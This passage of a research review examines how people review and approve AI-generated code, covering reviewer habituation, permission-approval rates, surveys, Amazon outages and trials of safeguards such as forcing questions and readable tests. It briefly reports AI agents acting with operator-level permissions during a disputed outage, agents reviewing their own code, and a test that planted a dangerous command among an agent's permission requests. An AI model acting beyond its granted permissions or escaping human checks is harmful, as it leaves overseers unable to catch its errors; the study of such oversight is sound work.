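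The balance of work can shift from writing to checking even when people spend less time checking. If an engineer goes from writing for six hours and checking for two to writing for two hours and checking for one and a half, checking rises from 25% to 43% of that time but takes half an hour less. Most participants reported spending less time on most of the tasks in the questionnaire. The study recorded only perceptions, and the METR trial showed that perceptions of time can be badly wrong. It also excluded anyone who was not currently using an AI assistant.

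### Do reviewers get used to agents?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, also used the AIDev data but reached a less reassuring conclusion. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the tenth of reviews where the reviewer had the least experience to 0.79 in the tenth where the reviewer had the most.

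In the same repositories, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose. This is hard to reconcile with Awan's general trend towards permissiveness. One possible explanation is that developers gave agents more of the routine work, which left harder changes for people to write. Yu and colleagues found no decline in the size of agents' pull requests, but size is a crude measure of difficulty.

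The central question is whether reviewers grew careless or the agents got better. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, habituation, because they would expect reviewers whose trust was justified to approve more often but inspect just as closely. However, the number of comments depends on how many problems reviewers find as well as how hard they look. Suppose reviewers leave an average of 0.3 comments when they approve a change and 1.2 when they do not. If better code raised approvals from 28% to 42%, about the rise between the first and last tenths, comments would fall by about 13% even if everyone read as carefully as before.

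That would account for more than half of the 22% drop in comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that the agents received updates during the period. Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after the pull request opened instead of 3.9, but this mostly reflects waiting and does not show how long anyone spent reading.

Later data show a different trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of public GitHub projects, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. Both findings could be true if more changes are reviewed but each review is lighter.

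Whether agents' changes get more independent review than human changes also depends on how the developer who set the agent to work is counted. In the same study, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by that developer, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' changes get more independent review if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

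### Review in one company

The company that He and colleagues studied had set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI within a year. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled, and review changed considerably:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
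| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, so reviewers did more in total but covered a smaller share of the code. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

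This looks more like overload than special trust in code written by AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the company's AI label were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and after the company set its target, they received about 9% more human comments. The pattern fits the queueing model of Bartolucci and Vivo, in which a busier reviewer sensibly lets riskier work through. But reviewers may also have relied on the automated reviews, which covered both labelled and unlabelled changes, and the data cannot separate this from lack of time.

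In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects, where human review comments per line of code fell as output grew. This rate falls whenever code grows faster than comments, even if reviewers write as many comments as before.

### Why acceptance rates do not measure bias

Companies that sell AI tools often know how many of the tools' suggestions people accept. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex.

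The approval rate alone cannot show that. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user rejects 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons. A user who catches every dangerous command would approve 96.9% of requests, compared with 97.0% for a user who catches none.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

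This is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than the 97%, because few people would run a clearly dangerous command on their own initiative. It may still exaggerate the problem in practice, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where losing a file would not have harmed them. The drop from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was using the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people perform badly.

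The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an earlier study by the company, experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The two measures would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how watchful experienced users are.

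Acceptance also depends on where people see a suggestion. At Google, developers applied 37.84% of the AI fixes they previewed in the code review tool and 59.69% of those they previewed in the code editor, according to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026). Some looked at a fix in the review tool and then applied it in the editor, where they could adjust it. Others typed in a correct fix by hand, so it was recorded as rejected even though they used the idea.

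*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tended to come after longer waits and to go to developers who had accepted more in the past. These patterns don't show whether the suggestions should have been accepted.

Merging a pull request is a more serious decision, but often not an independent one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by agents to make programs run faster. The person who had started the agent also merged 81% to 95% of the merged attempts from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, depending on the agent. Small repositories accepted 64% of attempts and large ones 44%. Stricter review, harder code or a larger share of submissions from strangers could explain the gap.

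Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found that peripheral developers, who are less involved in a project, were more likely than its core developers to merge agents' work without running the automatic checks. How often developers skip these checks is closer to a measure of verification than an acceptance rate is, because they can run or skip the checks whether or not the code is correct.

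### What happens to the code later

If reviewers were letting many more errors through, some should appear after merging. In the company with the doubling target, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging one of their own AI-labelled changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

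It is weaker evidence against a slow one. When new work rises rapidly, the share of reverts can fall even if the number of reverts grows, and the number per developer did grow, to about 1.4 times its earlier level. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall (1.8-fold). These fixes may have repaired old faults that the company previously had no time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. He and his colleagues could not tell which, because they had no records of the bugs themselves.

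Studies of how long code lasts have a similar difficulty, since deleted lines alone do not show whether people missed a fault or caught it. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' contributions to open-source projects are associated with more churn (later rewriting and deletion) than human contributions. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote substantially more code and also deleted significantly more. Later rewriting may mean that a reviewer missed a fault, but a developer who deletes a poor suggestion a minute after accepting it has caught the AI's error.

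## Surveys, interviews and incident reports

Repositories record what reviewers did but rarely why. Surveys and interviews can supply reasons, such as a long queue or an author who never read their own code. They measure automation bias poorly, because people who miss an error usually don't know about it and can't report it. Incident reports begin with an error that somebody found, but the people who write them often have a reason to blame either the tool or its user.

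### Reviewers at one large company

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at the large multinational software company where the researchers worked, apparently Microsoft. They chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request, and about 9% responded. Between 240 and 320 people answered each question that asked for a comparison with the time before AI-assisted coding. In the table, the remaining respondents to each question noticed no change.

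| Problem reported by reviewers | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description did not give the needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
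| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The author's revisions did not address comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

Several interviewees complained about authors who submit code they have not read. One said that people "don't look at the code they're producing" and, when asked about a choice, answer that the AI made it and they left it like that. About half the survey respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change, though the survey did not ask whether authors read their code.

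An author who submits an agent's work unread may trust the agent too much, or may have no particular faith in it and expect someone else to check the work. Another interviewee described colleagues who push out whatever the agent produced and expect "other people to be the checks and balances". They save themselves effort by leaving the checking to a reviewer, much as the workers in the economic models check less when someone else bears the consequences of an error.

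One reviewer has become less complacent. They used to go easier on colleagues whose code normally worked, but now check every change as closely as an intern's, because it is no longer clear how much of the code the colleague wrote or read. Others are tired, and 53% of survey respondents agreed that they had less patience and focus for code review than before, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee, whom the company expected to stay in full control of the code, said that "a switch flipped and I no longer had patience" to read line by line. Such fatigue will lead reviewers to miss errors even if they don't trust the AI.

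Another interviewee described an AI-generated fix for a mail program that solved the immediate problem but would have broken the way people view mail nearly all the time. The team noticed only after merging it. Accepting the change was an error of commission, but it is unclear from the account whether the reviewer trusted the AI, was in a hurry or could not see the wider effect from the changed lines.

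The interviews alone would have been too negative. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of code authors who mishandled their comments, while survey respondents said both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads see more of the worst behaviour. They also list untested changes among the problems that AI has eased, but the survey answers on testing were evenly split.

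### Why AI review did not clear the queue

Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. AI had been used to review code by 82%, and most of those used it at least half the time. Of those asked, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had worsened it, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said it had slowed them down.

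Even so, Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty. This difference could arise even if the tools save time, because the reviewers with the longest queues have the most reason to adopt them. A reviewer who uses AI to cut ten hours of weekly reviews to eight would still have more trouble keeping up than a colleague who has six hours of reviews and doesn't use AI. One interviewee built a review agent because reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

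The survey shows that AI review has not offset the extra work. For example, if the number of changes rises by 50% and AI cuts the review time for each by 20%, total review time still rises by 20%. The speed gains are also self-reported, and METR's trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

When reviewers see AI-generated comments on a change, 89% check whether the comments are valid or relevant. Checking protects against errors of commission, but not against errors of omission. 54% of respondents said that AI comments did not catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. This worry does not measure over-reliance, but it suggests that many reviewers know about the risk and have not found a way to deal with it. Respondents suggested useful remedies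 for imprecise or badly presented AI comments, but none for over-reliance.

Reviewers also accept some faulty AI comments after checking them. One interviewee had seen comments that looked plausible but made no sense, and people who followed them changed correct code and introduced new problems.

### What reviewers found useful

The survey also asked which practices, apart from AI review itself, had helped most. Respondents picked their top two from those they had used or seen others use:

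| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards code review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before the author requests review | 41% | 15% |
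| The system blocks changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The company offers review training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Teams hold meetings or send messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

This ranking favours common practices, because people could only choose practices they had encountered. Only 10% put training and knowledge-sharing sessions in their top two, but only 12% had any experience of them. That is roughly five in six of those with experience, compared with about two thirds for self-review by authors. The comparison is crude, since someone who has encountered only two practices will pick both.

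Newman and colleagues acknowledge that practices people call helpful may not improve review outcomes. Self-review makes the reviewer's job easier if the author really reads the code. But self-review can include an AI review, and an author who did not read the agent's code may not read the agent's review of it either. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting a change, then runs it again to check that they did. If the second run finds problems that the first should have caught, the author probably skipped the step or ignored the results, but the manager still does not know whether anyone has read the code if it finds none.

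The high score for explaining the author's intent is consistent with other survey answers. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem. Reading the code is enough to find a missing null check, but not to tell whether the author meant to add a feature or the AI added it unasked. Interviewees said they asked code authors about such additions and often learned that nobody had wanted them.

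### Few organisations have consistent rules

Engineers elsewhere describe similar pressures in the survey that Kerner reported. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations had agents review code that those agents wrote. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, ran the survey in the United States and Europe, and 325 participants finished it. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits when companies think they have a review problem. This conflict of interest matters most for the finding that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

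Only 14% of respondents said their organisations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisations apply guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team sets its own approach.

Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, though some of the others were fairly confident. Most respondents (82%) said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. It would help to know how the same people read human-written code, because reviewers skimmed code long before AI.

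Sixty-eight percent of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look, so a reviewer short of time may not be able to concentrate on the riskiest ones. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change could spread.

Most respondents (74%) said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. As at the company that Newman and colleagues studied, these checks don't cover errors the tool missed. Few organisations would notice if those errors became more common, because only 22% track defects that reach production. More (30%) track how many AI tokens they use, the units in which AI companies measure and bill usage. An organisation that lets agents review their own code and doesn't count the errors that reach production has no good way to tell whether this works.

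### Leaving security for the review

Security is a useful case because a program can do everything its user asked and still be unsafe. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work on a programming task with an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers could add a function for updating user profiles, set up a new project, or repair an upload program that sometimes mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security.

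Several developers said they treated the AI as a junior colleague whose work needed checking. Bappy and colleagues conclude from the interviews that AI shifts developers' thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. A developer who writes a profile function by hand has to decide how the program will identify who is making the request, but one who asks an agent for the function can leave that decision to the agent and notice it only later, if at all.

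In their abstract, they report that none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, but elsewhere in the paper they write that 12 of the 14 did not. At most two mentioned it, even though all 14 had just spent part of an hour discussing security.

Two developers found security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the AI's profile function took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the assigned repair and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. Its answer mentioned denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system to make it unavailable, and the developer admitted not having thought of them. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses. Most of the group, then, did not think about security at any point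 in the session, even during the review.

It is unclear how much of this was due to AI, because nobody in the newer study did the tasks without it. Developers in the earlier experiment with Google's Gemini also overlooked common weaknesses when they worked without AI. One developer in the newer study said he was satisfied with his result for research purposes but would not be in his actual job.

Developers' accounts of their own behavior are better evidence of a change, but the accounts differ. One developer said "I become lazy with AI tools" and admitted to overlooking things and not reading line by line. Others described careful routines, such as removing an agent's permission to write files. Bappy and colleagues also found that developers who began their careers before AI assistants did not reliably do better than those who had always had them. However, only two of the 14 participants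 succeeded, so the study could hardly have detected such a difference.

If developers do put off thinking about security until code review, they leave it to a stage when people have little time. The developer who submits the code expects to catch problems later, and the reviewer may have a dozen other changes waiting.

### Amazon's outages

Several outages at Amazon in late 2025 and early 2026 became well-known examples of what can go wrong with AI-assisted work. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and anonymous employees, and the company disputes some of it.

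In December 2025, a disruption affected a tool that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending. According to Futurism, employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved and that another AI assistant had played a part in an earlier outage. They said the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval in either case. Amazon blamed the December disruption on a user's misconfigured access controls, pointed out that it affected one service in one of 39 regions, and denied that the other outage had happened. The company then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

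A second engineer might have caught the mistake, and the new rule suggests that Amazon agreed. The company is right that a person with the same excessive permissions could have caused the same damage by hand. Those permissions explain how the damage was possible, but not why the engineer let the change go ahead. Amazon's statement does not describe what the engineer checked or believed, so the case is better evidence of missing rules than of automation bias.

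On March 2, 2026, customers of Amazon's retail site saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and named Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the causes. Amazon acknowledged that in one of its recent retail outages, presumably this one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and called the cause "unrelated to AI", on the grounds that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Last Week in AWS, a commentary on Amazon's cloud business, mocked this distinction.

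The engineer's mistake, as Amazon describes it, was an error of commission. The advice was wrong, and the lack of a limit on the damage was a separate failure. Whether the engineer showed automation bias depends on what other evidence was available. If the wiki page had an old date on it, or a newer page gave the right procedure, the engineer could have found the problem by opening the source. Not opening it would then be the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. If the page looked current and nothing contradicted it, an engineer who read it without AI would probably have made the same mistake, and the fault lies with whoever should have updated the wiki. Amazon's account doesn't settle the question, but of the company's outages, this one most resembles a case of automation bias.

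In a larger outage on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. NDTV puts the loss at 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many as on March 2. The internal documents attribute the outage to a change that someone deployed without formal documentation and approval. A reviewer could have caught the problem. These accounts do not link the outage to AI, and Amazon denies that AI was involved. Nevertheless, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* includes it in the opening example of how companies can stumble when they deploy AI. The March 2 outage, which has a known link to an AI tool, accounts for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days.

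*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report on an internal document for a meeting about the outages. According to the report, the document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. The deletion makes the company's denials harder to trust, but even the original wording would not show that AI had made outages more frequent. If engineers use AI for 60% of their changes, and those changes are as safe as ones made by hand, about 60% of the incidents caused by changes will still involve AI.

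### The rules Amazon adopted

According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would then require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied having such a requirement.

The internal documents describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two people to review a change, record it in an approval tool and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called this "controlled friction". As described, the rules apply whether or not AI helped to make a change, so Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI while making approval stricter for everyone who works on those systems. Treadwell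 also acknowledged that the company had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI, according to a CNBC report that Roytburg cites.

The approval tool directly addresses the March 5 failure, provided engineers can no longer bypass it. Two reviewers might not have prevented the March 2 error. Unless they asked where the engineer's information came from or already knew the correct procedure, they could have read the same outdated wiki and approved the change. A rule limited to AI-written code would not have applied, because the AI supplied only the advice.

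In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (October 2026) announced a revised guideline for Amazon's software engineers that stresses the outcome of their work over the tools they use. By that standard, an engineer would be responsible for the consequences of following a bad suggestion, whether it came from an AI tool or the wiki.

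## Trials of ways to make individuals check

Amazon's revised guideline makes engineers answerable for following bad advice but doesn't help them recognise it. Researchers have tried to help users do so by changing the tool so that it holds back its advice, prompts users with questions, shows its reasoning or marks the parts most likely to be wrong.

It is easy to make people reject more advice, but they may reject right and wrong advice alike. A safeguard should reduce acceptance of wrong advice without an equal rise in rejection of right advice. Only an experiment that measures both can show whether a safeguard is worthwhile, and it should count them as numbers of decisions, not percentages, because people who reject even a modest share of an accurate AI's right advice can lose more than they gain by catching its errors, as the recruiters did.

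### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor who might otherwise settle on the first plausible answer. With an AI, the interruption is meant to stop people from accepting advice just because the system usually seems right.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 paid online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first forcing design, participants had to click a button to see its advice. In the second, they answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The third made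 them wait 30 seconds for the advice. Two comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Results did not differ significantly among the forcing designs, or between the two comparison designs.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
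| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | no AI | 64% | 48% |
| Liked the system, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Found the system complex, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong. Judging by the averages, it fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, forcing gained about five right answers in 100 meals and lost about four. Even with forcing, participants did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

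Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings support this only in part. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but they did not like or trust them significantly less, and they found the task no harder. Most of the evidence for the trade-off is a correlation between lower trust and liking and better performance when the AI was wrong. The cause could run the other way, since people who notice mistakes have good reason to trust the system less.

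The benefit also seemed larger for people who enjoy effortful thought. Buçinca and colleagues used a short questionnaire about this trait to split the participants in half. Forcing reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57% in the group that enjoyed such thinking more, and from 50% to 37% in the other group. The second drop was not statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two groups responded differently. The share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second, and both increases were significant. Only the first group liked and trusted the forcing designs less.

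### Questions about an AI's plan

Many assistants now show a plan before they carry out a task, so the user can object early. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice its faults. They showed 214 paid online participants plans and drafts that the language model GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

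One group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the what-if group accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, and no group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but this is true only relative to the what-if question. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound plans, though that difference could be due to chance. The questions did not significantly increase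 participants' workload. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a designer who relied on users' preferences would have chosen the question with the most over-reliance.

A further analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between participants, contradicts these results. In it, the assumptions question halves the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question, and the order of the four groups is exactly reversed. People also appear to do better on the tasks with errors, although the simple percentages show that they did worse. Ghosh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the analysis may have counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the assumptions question doubled the odds of accurate feedback, and the trial would be good evidence that the question helps.

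An assistant can also raise the objections itself. *It makes you think* (2025) describes a system that attached critiques and alternatives to an AI's suggestions for a shortlist. The study divided 24 people between versions of the system, and the critiques prompted some of them to think critically about the suggestions. The researchers left measuring the size of the effect to future work. Bo and colleagues' less agreeable chatbot helped students find errors, but it had a list of the students' misconceptions, which an ordinary assistant would have to infer.

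None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens when people face the same question every day. They may learn to answer without thinking, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. Developers might do the same with a required text box on every pull request.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

In several experiments, explanations of the AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong, even though seeing the reasoning should help them find faults in it. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it. Examining it can also take about as much effort as solving the problem, which leaves little reason to do it.

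Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose between doing a task alone, checking the AI's answer and simply accepting it by weighing the effort of each option against the value of being right. They therefore predict that an explanation will reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the task. This reasoning is similar to that behind the economic models, but here the designer can change the effort checking takes as well as the reward.

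In five studies, 731 paid online participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the right one. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it on their own. For some participants, the screen also highlighted a path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares it reduced over-reliance, because checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that large. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and people who received them accepted about as many wrong exits as people with no explanation. In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted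 a wrong exit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward between 1 cent and 50 cents per correct maze. The larger reward reduced over-reliance, though by less than the highlighted path did in the same study. Money may have worked here, though it failed in some other experiments, because participants knew how to check an exit and only had to decide whether to make the effort.

The highlighted path probably meets the standard for a good safeguard. In an exploratory analysis, it raised overall accuracy on the large mazes, so people must have gained more by rejecting wrong answers than they lost by rejecting right ones. But the test conditions were favourable, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. A language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and even accurate explanations did not significantly help the Python programmers who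 judged AI-written assertions.

The same account applies to the subscription function that ignored time zones. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the function is wrong, and they would later lose two hours to a missed error. A check that is certain to find any error would then save them 12 minutes on average. If tracing the code through the database and the server settings takes 20 minutes, the developer will accept the function unchecked.

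Now suppose the change comes with a readable test. It sets the server to Singapore time and checks that a subscription expiring at 8:00 UTC is still active at 7:00 UTC. Reading and running the test takes two minutes, so it is worth doing. It fails because the local clock already shows 15:00, and the developer finds the error.

A readable test that leaves the server on UTC would take just as little time, but the faulty function would pass it, which could leave the developer more confident in the wrong code. For a function of one or two lines, even a good test may save little effort because the code is as easy to read as the test. Similarly, the highlighted path made no difference in the small mazes.

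### Tests and values that programmers can see

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tried something close to the readable test with 15 Python programmers, ten from academia and five from industry. They had to decide which of five versions of a short function, if any, was correct, and only one was. The basic assistant showed all five. With a second assistant, participants first marked whether correct code should pass each of two tests, which consisted of an input and an output. The assistant then removed any version whose behavior didn't match their answers. A third assistant showed only the input, and participants supplied the correct output.

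| | No tests first | Mark tests pass or fail | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time, in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Marking the tests significantly improved participants' judgement and reduced their workload, without significantly changing the time they took. To succeed, participants had to reject four wrong versions and accept the right one, so the improvement cannot come from simply being more suspicious of all the code. This is the best result for programmers among these trials, although the functions were very small and each had a clear description of what it should do.

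Better thinking explains only part of the improvement. The tests also removed one or two wrong versions, possibly the most tempting ones, so the programmers had fewer to judge. That is still a benefit, but it depends on the AI writing tests that expose its own mistakes, and the researchers picked tasks for which it had done so.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) made checking easier in another way, with an editor that displayed the values of variables beside the code and updated them after every edit. Seventeen programmers, 15 of them students, judged AI suggestions with or without this display. Those without it could still run the code and print values themselves.

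All six failed checks occurred without the display. In three, the programmer accepted wrong code, and in the other three, the programmer ran out of time before deciding. The researchers count running out of time as under-reliance, though those programmers may just have been slow. One programmer who accepted wrong code had relied on an incorrect comment that the program broke ties alphabetically.

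The difference was not significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). Five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. That difference would be significant, at about p = 0.03, but it combines two different kinds of failure after the fact. The display reduced mental effort on the task that used an unfamiliar code library, but not on the other task, which mostly involved repairing the faulty suggestion. The result is promising and fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

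### Highlighting code that may be wrong

A language model produces code in tokens, which are words or parts of words and symbols, and assigns each a probability. A tool could highlight the tokens with low probabilities to show where the model was unsure. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would be likely to edit. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each did three short tasks with faulty code from Codex. They did one task with each kind of highlighting and one with none, and had up to ten minutes for each.

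| | No highlights | Tokens the model was unsure of | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | none shown | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | none shown | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting the parts of the code to which the model assigned low probability had no benefit. A model may assign low probability to a variable's name because many names would work, and it can assign high probability to a mistake. In one task, the highlights marked words such as "if" and "return", which were correct, but not the extra zero that made the answer wrong.

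Highlighting the likely edits made programmers significantly faster than the other highlights did. It also made them somewhat faster than no highlights, but that difference was only borderline significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit, since average times were close to ten minutes in all three conditions.

The highlighting of likely edits was also unusually accurate. The researchers had other programmers repair the same pieces of code, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. This is close to giving participants an answer key, whereas a working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet.

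Even good highlights can lead to errors of omission. Programmers who saw the likely edits highlighted changed fewer of the other tokens, which saves time if the rest of the code is right. But in the task with the extra zero, deleting the highlighted character made the code pass every supplied test, though the function still gave a wrong answer in one unusual case. A tool trained on programmers' past edits could also repeat their blind spots, as could an AI reviewer trained on past reviews.

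### Warnings and training

A general warning is very easy to add, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it helps only if it leads people to check some of them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares ways to improve people's use of language model advice, including a fixed disclaimer like ChatGPT's, and acknowledges that the disclaimer's effect may not last in long-term use. Labels on AI-written code are more specific warnings, and in one small study they helped people fix more bugs.

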